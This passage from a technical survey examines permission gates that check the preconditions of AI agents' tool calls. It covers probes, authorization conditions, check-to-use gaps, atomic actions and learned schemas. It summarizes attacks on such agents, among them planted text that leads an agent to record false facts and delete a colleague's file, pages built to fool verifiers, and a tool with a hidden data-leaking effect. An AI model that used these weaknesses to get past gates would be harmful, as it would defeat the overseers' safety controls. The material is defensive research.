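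StateMirror missed 390 false assumptions. In most cases, it failed to identify what the call assumed, for instance because the assumption was hidden in a command-line option. Only 13 misses came from the probing step. On successful runs, recall fell to 0.532, largely because many errors in those runs depended on objects or temporary files that exist only while a program runs.

When Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 faulty calls along with the warnings, the agents repaired 95. In another test, the researchers repeated 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a problem, starting each from that point with blocking turned on. The agents needed 15.8% less time and 11.8% fewer tokens, but they solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking. The 79 runs came from a set of 475, so if all runs took equally long, the time saved over the whole set would be under 3%.

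StateMirror lets a call pass when a probe is inconclusive, which suits executability conditions but not authorization conditions. It missed 28% of the false assumptions in the main test. If every missed assumption had been that nobody else uses a file, a colleague would have lost a file each time.

A permission gate can use the same kind of probe and block when the result is undecided. But it can't check a precondition it never extracted, so authorization conditions should be written explicitly in the schema.

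### Four answers to an unknown precondition

A gate that cannot decide a precondition can do one of four things:

| Answer | Cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Full damage if the precondition is false | Executability conditions, if a failed call only returns an error |
| Block | Lost work if the precondition is true | Authorization conditions that nobody can check in time |
| Probe | A short delay | Facts that a read-only command can settle |
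| Ask a person | Waiting time and attention | Facts that no tool can read, and decisions that belong to the owner |

Let p be the probability that the precondition is false, h the harm from a wrongly allowed call, b the loss from a wrongly blocked one, and c the loss from running a probe that is always accurate. The expected loss is p·h for allowing the call, (1 − p)·b for blocking it, and c for probing.

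On the disk with 20 shared files among 100,000, p is 0.0002 for a random file. Suppose losing a shared file is 10,000 times as bad as leaving a junk file on the disk, so that b is 1 and h is 10,000. The expected loss is then 2 if the gate allows the deletion and about 1 if it blocks it. Probing is better than either if running the probe is less bad than leaving one junk file. The resources a probe uses don't depend on p, so if probes use few resources, the gate doesn't have to estimate probabilities for files it knows nothing about.

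Asking a person is more disruptive. Etzioni and Weld designed the softbot to balance the effort of finding something out against the nuisance of "pestering the human with questions". If the user wants to send a memo to someone called Satyanarayanan, there may be only one such person at the university, so the softbot looks before it asks. If the user wants to reach a Mitchell and doesn't mention a workplace, looking could mean searching the entire internet. The softbot estimates how much work a search would take before starting it, and asks for more details if it would take too much.

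A gate can request either a fact or a permission from a person, and it must record the two differently. If a colleague confirms that nobody else uses the file budget, the gate can record shared(budget) as false. If the owner replies that the agent may delete budget anyway, the gate should add a single-use approval and leave the entry for shared(budget) unchanged. Changing that entry to false would also satisfy the precondition for every other tool that requires the file to be unshared.

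A sensible way to check an authorization condition is to probe first, ask a person if the probe doesn't settle it, and block the call until someone answers.

### How far language models plan beyond what they have seen

The gate has to block fewer actions if the agent looks before it acts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of looking first. In its main test, a model has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without being told how the rooms connect. One prompt tells the model to rely only on connections it has seen, so it moves into an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. Another tells it to guess the missing connections, plan the whole route and replan whenever a move fails. Some of the guessing models also received statistics, such as how often room 2 is east of room 1 (in 86% of the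 buildings).

The table gives averages per problem for three models, for the shortest and the longest routes:

| Instruction | Failed attempts, 2 moves | Model calls, 2 moves | Failed attempts, 5–6 moves | Model calls, 5–6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only what you have seen | 0.02 | 3.14 | 0.07 | 6.62 |
| Guess the rest | 1.93 | 2.93 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| Guess with statistics | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.87 | 3.87 |

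The models found the coin almost every time under all three instructions. Looking first took 7% to 26% more model calls than guessing without statistics, depending on route length, but avoided nearly all failed attempts. Guessing with good statistics took far fewer calls than guessing without them, but still led to far more failed attempts than looking first.

Huang and colleagues also had the models write the problem in PDDL for a classical planner to solve. The models treated the statistics almost as facts, and the higher a connection's percentage, the more often they wrote it into the file. Plain PDDL can't express "probably", so the models had to either state a likely connection as a fact or leave it out. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes wrote in a likely connection even after observing that it wasn't there. The statistics were exactly right for the test problems, so the experiment doesn't measure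 how much damage wrong ones would do.

If a language model fills in a gate's recorded state, it can record guesses as facts, and every later check will rely on them. Facts should be added to the record only from tool results and answers from authorized people.

Failed attempts did no harm in these tests because the simulator rejected any move through a wall. A real tool would carry out a command to delete a colleague's file. Huang and colleagues recommend looking before acting when failures are costly or irreversible, as in automated laboratory work, but they have not tested this advice outside their simulations.

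### Facts that an agent cannot safely look up

An agent may be unable to meet the preconditions of a sensing action. XII's schema for `ls -a` requires a readable folder, and the cleanup agent may have no access to the service that stores the backups. An agent that can change access rights might make the folder readable first, so the schema for the tool that changes them needs its own authorization conditions. A safer option is to let the gate run the probe with read rights that the agent lacks, but the verdict can then leak information. If the gate blocks the removal of a private folder and its message names the file `thesis` as the reason, the agent learns the name of a file it was not allowed to see. The gate may have to return a vaguer message, which makes the error harder to repair.

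**Probes with effects.** Sensing actions by definition don't change the world, but the real commands agents use for sensing often do. Opening a message can mark it as read, and trying a password can lock an account. Checking whether a Python module exists by importing it runs the module's code, which can have effects of its own. StateMirror avoids this by inspecting the source files. XII's schemas distinguish between effects that change the world and effects that only change the agent's information, so a designer can list both for the same command. The gate must then check a probe like any other call. A probe can also make the agent lose a permission. If a rule removes the email tool once the agent has read untrusted content, an agent that opens a web page to check an email address can no longer send email to that address.

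Some facts can be learned only by taking an irreversible action. Golden and colleagues illustrate this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors. Behind one is a lady, and behind the other is a tiger that will kill him. He can find out what is behind a door only by opening it. Opening the right door would work, so a successful plan exists, but no planner is guaranteed to find it. Golden and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of a complete planner, one that finds a plan whenever one exists, makes no sense for such problems.

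An agent faces the same problem with a one-time recovery code if the only way to test the code is to use it up. If a program has no documentation and its owner has left, the agent may not find out that the program needs a certain file until the file is gone. The agent can't check either case with a read-only probe, and it may have nobody to ask, so the gate should block the call.

Sometimes a designer can replace the irreversible act with a reversible one. Instead of deleting the file, the agent could move it to a holding folder for a month. If a program fails or a colleague complains, the agent can put the file back. If nothing happens, that is some evidence that nobody needs the file, though a program that runs only once a year might still use it.

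## False observations, wrong effect lists and changes made by others

A conservative gate blocks calls that depend on unknown facts. A false entry is more dangerous because the gate treats it as true. An entry can be false because somebody reported something untrue, a tool did something other than what its schema lists, or another person changed something after the agent looked.

Lifschitz's theorem doesn't apply in any of these cases, because its proof assumes that the record is true before every call. Positive preconditions also stop being safe when the record contains false facts. If backed_up(notes) is on record but no backup exists, the gate allows delete(notes) and the file is lost. Missing facts, by contrast, can only make a positive precondition block calls that should be allowed.

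### Claims and planted text

Suppose a text file in the same folder as budget contains the sentence "Nobody uses these files any more." If the cleanup agent reads it while looking for junk, and the model can write to the record, it may enter shared(budget) as false. The gate will then allow the deletion. A filter for planted instructions would miss the sentence because it doesn't tell the agent to do anything. The sentence may also be a note that was true two years ago rather than an attack.

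In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) distinguish this false-precondition path from the better-known one, in which the agent obeys a planted command. They replayed 4,805 unsafe tasks planned by GPT-5.4. When a safety prompt was the only protection, 51% of the unsafe actions that came from planted commands went through, compared with 86% of those that came from false beliefs.

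The designer can prevent this by stating, for each kind of fact, which source may add it:

| Fact | Accepted source | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| shared(f) | The file server's sharing settings | A note in the folder |
| backed_up(f) | The backup service, after comparing the copy with the original | A file name that ends in "backup" |
| approved(dispute) | The status field in the bank's database | The customer |
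| approved(r, a) | The owner's click in a separate window | An email signed with the owner's name |

A policy must name more than a trusted tool, because a tool that works correctly can still return text that an attacker wrote. Agenra, the policy language of Shivakumar and colleagues, therefore names a single field of a single result. In their main example, an agent may send a report to Alice at the address in the company directory. Before the agent starts, the policy fixes the lookup tool, its exact arguments and the field that holds the address. The agent can't send anything until that lookup succeeds.

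If a second lookup returns the same address, nothing changes. If it returns a different or malformed one, the gate discards the address and blocks sending for the rest of the task, without determining which answer was right. If the directory is wrong from the start, the gate will enforce the wrong address.

Agenra can also require that the email's text come from the tool that removes private fields, and reject the same words from another tool. Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from earlier agent runs and found five that the policy admitted without this rule. With the rule, the gate rejected all five and still allowed all six legitimate call sequences. The rule covers only the last step, so an agent could still run an attacker's text through the cleaning tool and send the result. Another rule has to restrict what goes into that tool.

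### Evidence-carrying agents

Zhang and colleagues built a whole gate around this principle, for agents that work from web pages, documents and screenshots. They call the result an evidence-carrying agent. Each of five kinds of action has an action schema with three or four preconditions. To click on an element with label ℓ at position (x, y), for example, the agent needs:

- ui_element(ℓ, x, y): the element is at that position
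- task_match(ℓ): it fits the task
- safe_source(ℓ): it comes from a trusted source

The model proposes the click, but nothing it writes can satisfy these preconditions. Separate programs, called verifiers, examine the same page and issue certificates. One reads the page's source code, one recognizes text in the screenshot, and one reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page for screen readers. A certificate contains a fact's type, value, location on the page and source, along with the verifier that issued it, a confidence level, a time and a trust label.

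The gate allows the action if every precondition has a suitable certificate. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it prompts the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts a precondition or if a required source is missing.

In 200 constructed tasks, the gate let through none of the 140 unsafe actions, and the agent completed all 60 harmless tasks. With 140 trials, a true failure rate of up to 2.7% is still plausible. When the gate consulted only one verifier, 40% of the attacks that used false facts succeeded. In 120 tasks in a real browser, the gate again let no unsafe action through, but the agent completed only 85.7% of the harmless tasks.

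Language models did badly as a replacement for the gate. GPT-5.4, acting as a safety judge, allowed 99% of the unsafe actions in a 500-task test, and the best of four improved versions still allowed 79%. In the replay, a gate that accepted certificates from the model stopped no unsafe actions.

### A bound on wrongful approval

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the gate wrongly allows a call. Let U be the set of the call's preconditions that lack real support, and ε_p the probability that a verifier wrongly certifies precondition p. Let δ_schema be the probability that the schema omits a precondition that matters, and δ_impl the probability that the call bypasses the gate. Then

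P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p, with the sum taken over all p in U.

If the schema is complete and an unsupported call goes through the gate, the call can pass only if at least one verifier makes a mistake. The probability of this is at most the sum of the verifiers' error probabilities. For four unsupported preconditions with an error rate of 1% each, the sum is 4%. If there is also a 1% chance that the schema is incomplete, the bound rises to 5%.

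Adding the four 1% error rates gives 4%, which is higher than necessary for a single call. The gate requires a certificate for every precondition, so if all four are unsupported, the call passes only if all four get false certificates. The probability of that is at most 1%, the error rate of any one of them. The 4% bound better describes an attacker who makes four attempts, each with a different precondition unsupported. After 100 attempts at 1% each, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the attacker's chance of success.

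Missing preconditions can matter far more than verifier errors. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it produced 46% of the 50 preconditions that experts had listed, by a strict count. Zhang and colleagues set δ_schema to the remaining 54%, which would raise the bound in the example to 58%. Even 58% is optimistic, because a single missing precondition makes a schema incomplete. If a tool needs four preconditions and the model finds each independently with a probability of 46%, about 96% of schemas will lack at least one.

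An error rate of 1% is also an average over ordinary pages, and an attacker can build a page on which the verifier always fails. Four kinds of attack fooled the accessibility verifier in all 400 attempts, even after Zhang and colleagues strengthened the verifiers. The gate still blocked the attempted actions, because it trusts a source only if at least one verifier marks it as trusted and none marks it as untrusted.

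Using several verifiers helps less if they can all fail together. When they all read the same web page, whoever controls that page controls what they read. A coordinated attack on verifiers without the fixes succeeded in all 100 attempts.

### When a result fails its check

Even a record with only true facts becomes false if a tool does not do what its schema lists. One defense is to check each result before updating the record. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool a precondition on the recorded state and a postcondition on the result. The program goes through the following steps:

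1. It finds tools that might help and skips those whose preconditions fail.
2. It runs the best remaining tool.
3. It checks the result against the tool's postcondition.
4. If the result passes, it updates the record. If not, it marks the tool as failed and tries the next one.

In one of their examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first weather service returns the temperature but no humidity, so its result fails the postcondition. The program discards the result and queries a second service, which returns a complete answer.

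The checks clearly improve task success. With GPT-5.2, Liu and colleagues measured these average success rates on three kinds of task from MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real online services:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |
| Best competing method | 51.5% |

Postconditions helped more than preconditions, partly because some tools report success and return nothing. Such empty results made up 6.3% of all calls.

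The trouble is in the update rule. If S is the recorded state and r the result, the new record is

S′ = Update(S, r) if r passes the postcondition,
S′ = S otherwise.

The second line keeps the old record even though the tool has already run, and nothing undoes what the tool did. This is harmless for a weather service, because reading the weather changes nothing. But suppose a payment tool transfers the money and its reply lacks a confirmation number. The result fails the postcondition, so the record still contains no payment, and the program tries the next payment tool, which pays again.

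Such cases may be common. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls before they ran and 11.8% afterwards. So in roughly one call in eight, a tool ran but the record contains no trace of it. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of these calls changed anything, and any damage would affect their success rates only if a task's score happened to depend on it.

The postcondition also tests only the tool's reply, so a tool that returns a well-formed "deleted" without deleting the file passes the test. To catch this, the gate would have to check the disk after the call.

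### A timeout on delete(f)

When a result fails its check, or no result arrives, the gate should assume only that the tool may have done any part of what its effect list contains. With a record of facts known to be true (T) and known to be false (F), the update is

T′ = T − (Add ∪ Delete),
F′ = F − (Add ∪ Delete).

When a call may not have finished, the gate marks every fact on the tool's effect list as unknown. If the list covers everything the tool can change, the new record is correct whether the call did all of its work, some of it or none. The gate could keep the entry for a fact that already had the value the call would give it, but this is risky. For example, a second backup that stops halfway may have damaged the first copy.

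Suppose the agent calls delete(notes) and the file server doesn't answer within 30 seconds. Before the call, notes was on the disk, had a backup and was unshared. The agent also has erase_backup(f), which the gate allows only if f is still on the disk, and save_new(f), which requires that no file named f exist. What happens next depends on the update:

| Update after the timeout | file(notes) | erase_backup(notes) | save_new(notes) |
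|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old record | True | Allowed. If the deletion went through, the last copy is lost. | Blocked |
| Assume success | False | Blocked | Allowed. If the deletion failed, the new file overwrites the old one. |
| Mark effects as unknown | Unknown | Blocked | Blocked |

Only the last update is safe for both tools. The agent can then list the folder. If notes is gone, the gate records file(notes) as false. If notes is still there, the request may be queued and could delete the file later, so the gate should return the entry to true only once the server confirms that the request is finished or cancelled.

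Soteria, the system that verifies branching plans, takes a simpler way out and stops the run when a postcondition fails.

### Charging before the tool runs

Agenra counts attempts, so its limits don't depend on knowing what each call did. Its gate deducts a call from the quota and uses up any approval before the tool runs. It never restores either, even if the tool fails or nobody learns the outcome. If the policy allows one email to Alice, the agent gets one attempt. Shivakumar and colleagues prove that at most one send reaches the mail tool, whatever the tool reports.

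The drawback is that Alice may get no email at all. ToolFence, by contrast, returns permissions for calls it can confirm never ran. Similarly, Dyad, an open-source app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, refunds a user's quota when a message fails. Refunds are more convenient, but safe only if the failure report is true.

Agenra's advance search for forbidden sequences must also allow for uncertain outcomes, so the designer supplies the possible outcomes of each call, including failures. In the email example, the outcomes were the actual outputs of local test tools, format errors, and a send that fails before the message is stored. With sequences limited to eight events, the search covered 12.3 million cases in 154 seconds and found no violation. Such a search can miss violations that depend on outcomes the designer left out.

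The core of the gate is itself a Lean program, so many of the proofs concern the same code that checks the calls. They still rest on several assumptions:

| Proved in Lean | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|
| The gate uses up quotas and approvals before it releases a call | The Python code runs exactly the call that Lean checked |
| Each argument with a required source comes from that source | The designer labeled the sources correctly |
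| The search finds every violation within its length limit, given the supplied outcomes | The supplied outcomes include everything that can happen |
| Accepted policy revisions keep old workflows, if calls run one at a time | Tools have only the effects that their schemas list |

The last assumption is easy to break. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool that processes several items at once but left some of its effects off the list, and the gate allowed a deletion that no schema listed.

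### Effects that follow from other effects

A schema can also omit an effect because the tool causes it only indirectly. Suppose share_dir(d) shares a folder, and therefore every file in it, with the whole team. Its add list includes shared_dir(d) but not shared(f) for each file f in the folder. If notes is in the folder, the record still lists shared(notes) as false after the call, so the gate allows delete(notes) and a colleague loses the file.

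Planning researchers call this the ramification problem. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, describes listing every effect of an action by hand as difficult, if not impossible, in complex domains. Lin's program lets the schema writer list only direct effects and state the connections once, as rules. The rule for folders is:

in(f, d) ∧ shared_dir(d) causes shared(f).

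From this, the program can work out the missing effects of every action. It adds shared(f) to the effects of share_dir(d) for each file f in the folder. It also adds a conditional effect to the tool that moves a file, so that the file becomes shared if the new folder is shared. A person writing the lists by hand could easily forget the second case, since moving a file seems unrelated to sharing.

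The rule uses the word "causes" because it has to have a direction. The plain logical statement "if a file is in a shared folder, the file is shared" would also be true after share_dir(d) if notes had somehow left the folder, a reading that "causes" excludes.

The rule also cannot make shared(notes) false again. If the owner stops sharing the folder, the record keeps the entry as true, and the gate blocks more deletions than necessary. Removing the entry takes another rule, which must make an exception for files that somebody has shared individually.

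Lin's program writes out every rule for every named object, so it needs a fixed list of objects. It can't derive an effect for an unrecorded file or from an unstated connection. Another approach is to derive effects from a tool's code.

### The gap between check and use

Even with accurate sources and perfect effect lists, an entry can become false when somebody else changes something. The agent confirms at nine o'clock that notes has a backup. At ten, a colleague clears out the backup drive. At eleven, the gate looks up backed_up(notes), finds it true and allows the deletion.

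Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has long been familiar in operating systems, where the gap between the check and the use is often a fraction of a second. The gap is much longer for agents built on language models, because the model has to read each result and choose the next call.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in such agents. It examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then adding an appointment. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. This count doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong.

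They then tried three defenses with the model GPT-4o:

- They rewrote the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- They had a model label risky pairs of tools in advance and watched for those pairs. This caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
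- They fused risky pairs into a single tool, so that the model no longer had to think between the two calls. In one environment, the gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain why the initial 12% is so much lower than the 55 vulnerable plans would suggest. They describe the fused tools as atomic, but a gap of 0.07 seconds remains.

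*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on web pages built to change while an agent is planning. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 by the time it clicks. On other pages, an advertisement covers a button or a login code expires. All ten open-source agents tested failed on at least one type of change. Agents that select a button by its identifier rather than its screen position often coped with the advertisement. But this didn't help with the ticket, because the button stays the same and only the price changes.

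A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists only these two studies of the problem.

### Expiry, rechecking and atomic actions

The available remedies leave gaps of different lengths:

| Remedy | Remaining gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time for each fact | Until the fact expires | A new lookup after expiry |
| Recheck just before the call | Often a fraction of a second | A lookup before every call |
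| Lock | None, if everyone respects the lock | Other people have to wait |
| Tool that tests and acts in one step | None for the facts it tests | The tool has to support it |

**Expiry.** The gate can store a time with each entry and treat the fact as unknown once the entry is too old. If changes happen at random at an average rate λ, the probability that a fact has changed by age t is 1 − e^(−λt). Suppose an unshared file becomes shared once a year on average. The probability that its entry is out of date is then 1.9% after a week and about two in a million after a minute. An agent that deletes 100 files that week-old entries list as unshared will, on average, delete about two shared ones. Entries for facts that nobody can change, such as the original fare of an airline ticket, never need to expire.

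*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an early proposal for an internet standard, describes a permit that is valid briefly, for one use and only for the exact arguments. Just before the tool runs, the program checks the permit again and confirms that no policy has changed since the permit was issued. But if a colleague shares a file in the meantime, no policy changes, so a permit to delete that file stays valid until it expires.

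**Rechecking.** Jiang and colleagues' program watches the page for changes while the model is planning. Immediately before the click, it checks whether anything relevant has changed and, if so, cancels the click and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but can't remove it, because browsers offer no way to freeze a page. The program also can't detect a new price that the shop's server has but the page doesn't show yet.

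*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that no amount of rechecking can guarantee that a call is still permitted when it runs. Suppose the gate approves a call in state s, where it is permitted, and somebody then changes the state to s*, where it is not. The tool still runs in s*, because the gate has already approved the call. A second check just before the tool runs has the same problem, since the state can change after that check too. More information or stricter rules don't help, because the verdict was correct for the state the gate examined. The proof assumes that other people can act at any moment, so it doesn't apply if nobody else can change the relevant facts.

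The gap between checking the preconditions and acting is usually longer when a person has to approve the action. If a request for approval is sent to the owner at nine and the owner agrees at two, other things can change during those five hours. The gate has to test the other preconditions again after the owner approves, in the same step as the action.

**Atomic actions.** An action is atomic if nothing else can happen between its parts. The most practical version is a tool that takes the condition as an argument. Suppose the file server gives each file's entry a version number, which goes up whenever the contents or the sharing settings change. The agent looks up budget and gets version 17, shared with nobody. The gate then replaces the deletion with

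delete_if(budget, 17).

The server compares the version and deletes the file in one indivisible step. If a colleague has gained access in the meantime, the version is now 18 and the server refuses to delete the file. The agent loses only the time it takes to do another lookup. A shop could solve the ticket problem the same way by accepting a maximum price with the order.

The check has to happen where the fact is stored. Fernandez classifies Cedar and AWS's access controls as having a gap between check and action, because they return a decision and leave the action to another program. Fernandez classifies Kubernetes, which manages programs on clusters of computers, as partly atomic. It closely ties the check of a single object to the change of that object, but a limit shared by many objects can change between those two steps.

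The cleanup agent has this problem with backups. The file server can test whether budget is shared, but the backup is on another service, and no single step covers both services. The agent can solve this with a lock. It first asks the backup service to lock the copy so that nobody can erase it, then checks that the copy is good and deletes the original. The lock has to stay on after the deletion because the backup is now the only copy.

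## Conditions that nobody listed, and where schemas come from

Probes, expiry times and locks protect only the conditions written into a schema. A call can meet every listed condition and still do harm because the schema's author overlooked another.

### The qualification problem

In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy calls the difficulty of listing every condition for an action the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Even when a rule has so many conditions that it is almost impossible to apply, somebody will still think of another.

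Suppose somebody sues the company that owns the cleanup agent's disk. The company's lawyers place the file `draft` under a legal hold, an order to keep every copy of a document that may serve as evidence. The agent has backed up `draft` and confirmed that nobody else uses it. All three preconditions of `delete(draft)` are met, so the gate allows a deletion that may be illegal.

If the schema's author had made on_hold(f) a kind of fact, the gate could mark it as unknown and block the call. But the vocabulary contains only file(f), backed_up(f) and shared(f). These distinguish 2³ = 8 situations for each file, and a world with the hold looks the same as a world without it. None of the methods for unknown initial states can separate the two:

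- A three-valued record can mark a fact as unknown only if the fact has a name.
- The set of possible states has shrunk to a single state, so the gate appears to have complete information. A conformant plan for that state can include the deletion.
- A sensing action reveals the facts on its list, and no list includes the hold.
- Local closed-world information can guarantee a complete list of files, but not a complete list of reasons to keep them.
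- A probability belongs to a state, and no state mentions the hold.

McCarthy similarly argued that people never assign a probability to a sea monster swallowing the boat, because they settle on the normal reading of the situation before they think of the monster.

His own remedy was to treat "something that prevents the action" as a kind of object. In his blocks example, moving block x puts it on block y unless something prevents the move. Separate rules state what can prevent it, such as another block on top of x. Circumscription then assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts, which is the closed-world assumption applied to obstacles. This lets a planner get started, and if the oars are missing, the boat stays on the shore. But if the obstacle is a lack of authorization that doesn't follow from the known facts, the same assumption fails open, and the action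 can go ahead without permission.

The format is still useful for a gate. A designer can give delete(f) the precondition that nobody has recorded an objection to deleting f. The lawyers can then enter their hold as an objection, even if the schema's author had never heard of legal holds. This works only if the lawyers know that the record exists. A positive precondition, cleared(f), is stricter because it requires the owner to approve the deletion, and the owner may think of objections that the schema's author did not. However, someone must then ask the owner about every file or group of files.

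The language model may also notice a danger that no schema lists, but not reliably. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* tested 23 models on robot tasks without telling them which actions were dangerous. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby, and the safe plan puts it in a drawer instead of on the table. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to find a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Among 18 open models, the share of tasks with a working plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share in which the model avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

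### Hand-written rules and corrections from labelled runs

Rules written by hand can be too strict or too loose. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested two sets of expert rules written for AgentSpec, one for agents that run Python code and one for simulated household robots. The code rules were too strict and flagged 31 safe runs in the test set. The robot rules were too loose and missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs.

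Their program, AutoSpec, corrects such rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It starts with the expert rules and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent, such as "reads credentials" or "contacts an external host". It then repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current rules to all labelled runs and collects the errors.
2. It searches for the smallest combination of predicates that is true in the unsafe runs the rules missed and false in the safe runs they flagged.
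3. It uses those predicates to generate edits: adding a condition, an exception or an alternative, or dropping a condition.
4. It keeps the edited rules that score best on the labelled runs, and stops if none improves the score.

In one example, the first rule blocks every script that makes a network call. It wrongly blocks nine scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads software libraries. It also misses a script that steals credentials through a second process, where the test for network calls does not detect the connection. After two rounds, the rule blocks a script if

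(net_call ∧ ¬package_manager) ∨ (reads_credentials ∧ external_host).

The exception removes the false alarms, but it also allows a script that installs a package and uploads private source code, provided the script reads no credentials.

To test the method on new runs, Ma and colleagues had AutoSpec learn from 70% of the runs and applied the resulting rules to the other 30%. False alarms lower the precision, and missed unsafe runs lower the recall:

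| Rules | Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | Code | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Written by experts | Household robot | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Corrected by AutoSpec | Code | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
| Corrected by AutoSpec | Household robot | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.842 |

The expert rows come from different test sets, so the comparison is rough. There were also few new runs, about 57 for code and 30 for robots. The code results may be too favorable, because GPT-5.1-Codex wrote the safe runs from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates.

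AutoSpec can only combine existing predicates. Suppose a reviewer labels the deletion of draft unsafe because of the legal hold, and the deletion of notes safe. If every predicate has the same value in both runs, no rule can separate them. Ma and colleagues point out that errors remaining at the end indicate where the library needs a new predicate. A designer could learn of the missing condition this way, but only after an agent has deleted a file under a hold and a reviewer has noticed.

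### Drafts from policy text and from code

A language model can draft schemas from a written policy, as in Soteria, where He and colleagues then check the policy clause by clause for rules that no formula covers. This review can't find a condition that the policy itself omits. Unreviewed drafts tend to be too loose. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the experts' preconditions.

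Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, derive effects from a tool's code. In their example, a tool called write_file is described only as writing text to a file, but its code also sends the size of the text to an outside server that collects usage statistics. The researchers added this hidden effect themselves to imitate a recent data leak in the agent OpenClaw.

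The program examines every path a tool's code could take and records each library call that reaches the file system or the network. For write_file, it lists both the file write and the network write. An agent's user can then forbid the tool for secret projects, even if its description doesn't mention the network write.

This analysis tends to block too much, because it runs before anyone knows the arguments. It can't determine whether write_file writes to the project folder or to a system file, so a policy that allows writes only in the project folder has to reject the tool. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox, which checks the actual path or address during the call. A second analysis confirms that the developer wrapped every operation and that the code can't alter the sandbox's settings.

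The evaluation replayed three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The code analysis alone stopped all three harmful versions, but also one harmless one. With the sandboxes, the prototype decided all six cases correctly, compared with three for a single fixed sandbox around all the tools. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

The prototype analyzes tools written in Rust. Python and JavaScript are harder to analyze reliably, and the analysis does not cover shell commands, databases or web services. The effects are also coarse, so "writes to the network" could mean sharing a file with a colleague or publishing it. The method supplies only effects. Adam and colleagues assume that somebody else provides the policy, so a person or a model still has to supply the authorization conditions.

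### Learning a schema from successful runs

If a tool has no documentation and no readable code, a program can still learn a schema by watching the tool work. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from a record of successful runs that includes the complete state before and after each action. Their method keeps as a precondition everything that was true before every run of the action. It lists as an effect everything that any run changed:

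pre(a) = ⋂ s,
eff(a) = ⋃ (s′ − s).

Here s is the state before a run of action a, and s′ is the state after it. Both states list false facts as well as true ones, so "not shared" counts as an entry. The symbol ⋂ keeps the entries common to all the states, and ⋃ collects the changes from all the runs.

The 2017 method treats deleting each file as a separate action. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the method to schemas with parameters, so it can learn one schema for delete(f) from runs on different files.

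Suppose people deleted three files by hand before the company introduced the agent. The fact open(f) means that a program has f open. The deletion tool works on any existing file, open or not:

| Run | file | backed_up | shared | open | Preconditions left after this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete(report) | True | True | False | False | file, backed_up, not shared, not open |
| delete(log) | True | False | False | False | file, not shared, not open |
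| delete(plan) | True | True | True | False | file, not open |

In each run, only file(f) changed, from true to false, so the learned effect is ¬file(f).

The result is too strict because "not open" is not a real precondition. Nobody happened to delete an open file, so the method could not rule the condition out. One successful deletion of an open file would remove the condition.

The learned schema allows a call only when every real precondition for the tool to work is met. Each such precondition was true before every successful run, since the run would otherwise have failed, so the method never removes it.

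The method can miss some effects, but the learned effects are also safe, meaning that the schema's prediction is correct in every state where it allows the call. Suppose the tool also closes the file. All three files were already closed before their runs, so nobody saw that effect. For the same reason, the learned schema requires the file to be closed, and closing a closed file changes nothing.

Many other learning programs look only for a schema consistent with the observed runs. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* gives the example of a schema with the right effects and no preconditions, which fits every successful run but allows calls that will fail.

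More runs make the strict schema more useful. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of facts and d the number of values a fact can take. Stern and Juba prove that

m ≥ (2 ln d) · |A|/ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

runs are enough to solve all but a share ε of new problems, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For five actions, 20 true-or-false facts, and ε and δ both at 5%, that comes to about 3,800 runs. Fewer may suffice in practice, and the new problems must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

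The guarantee that the schema is never too loose rests on several assumptions:

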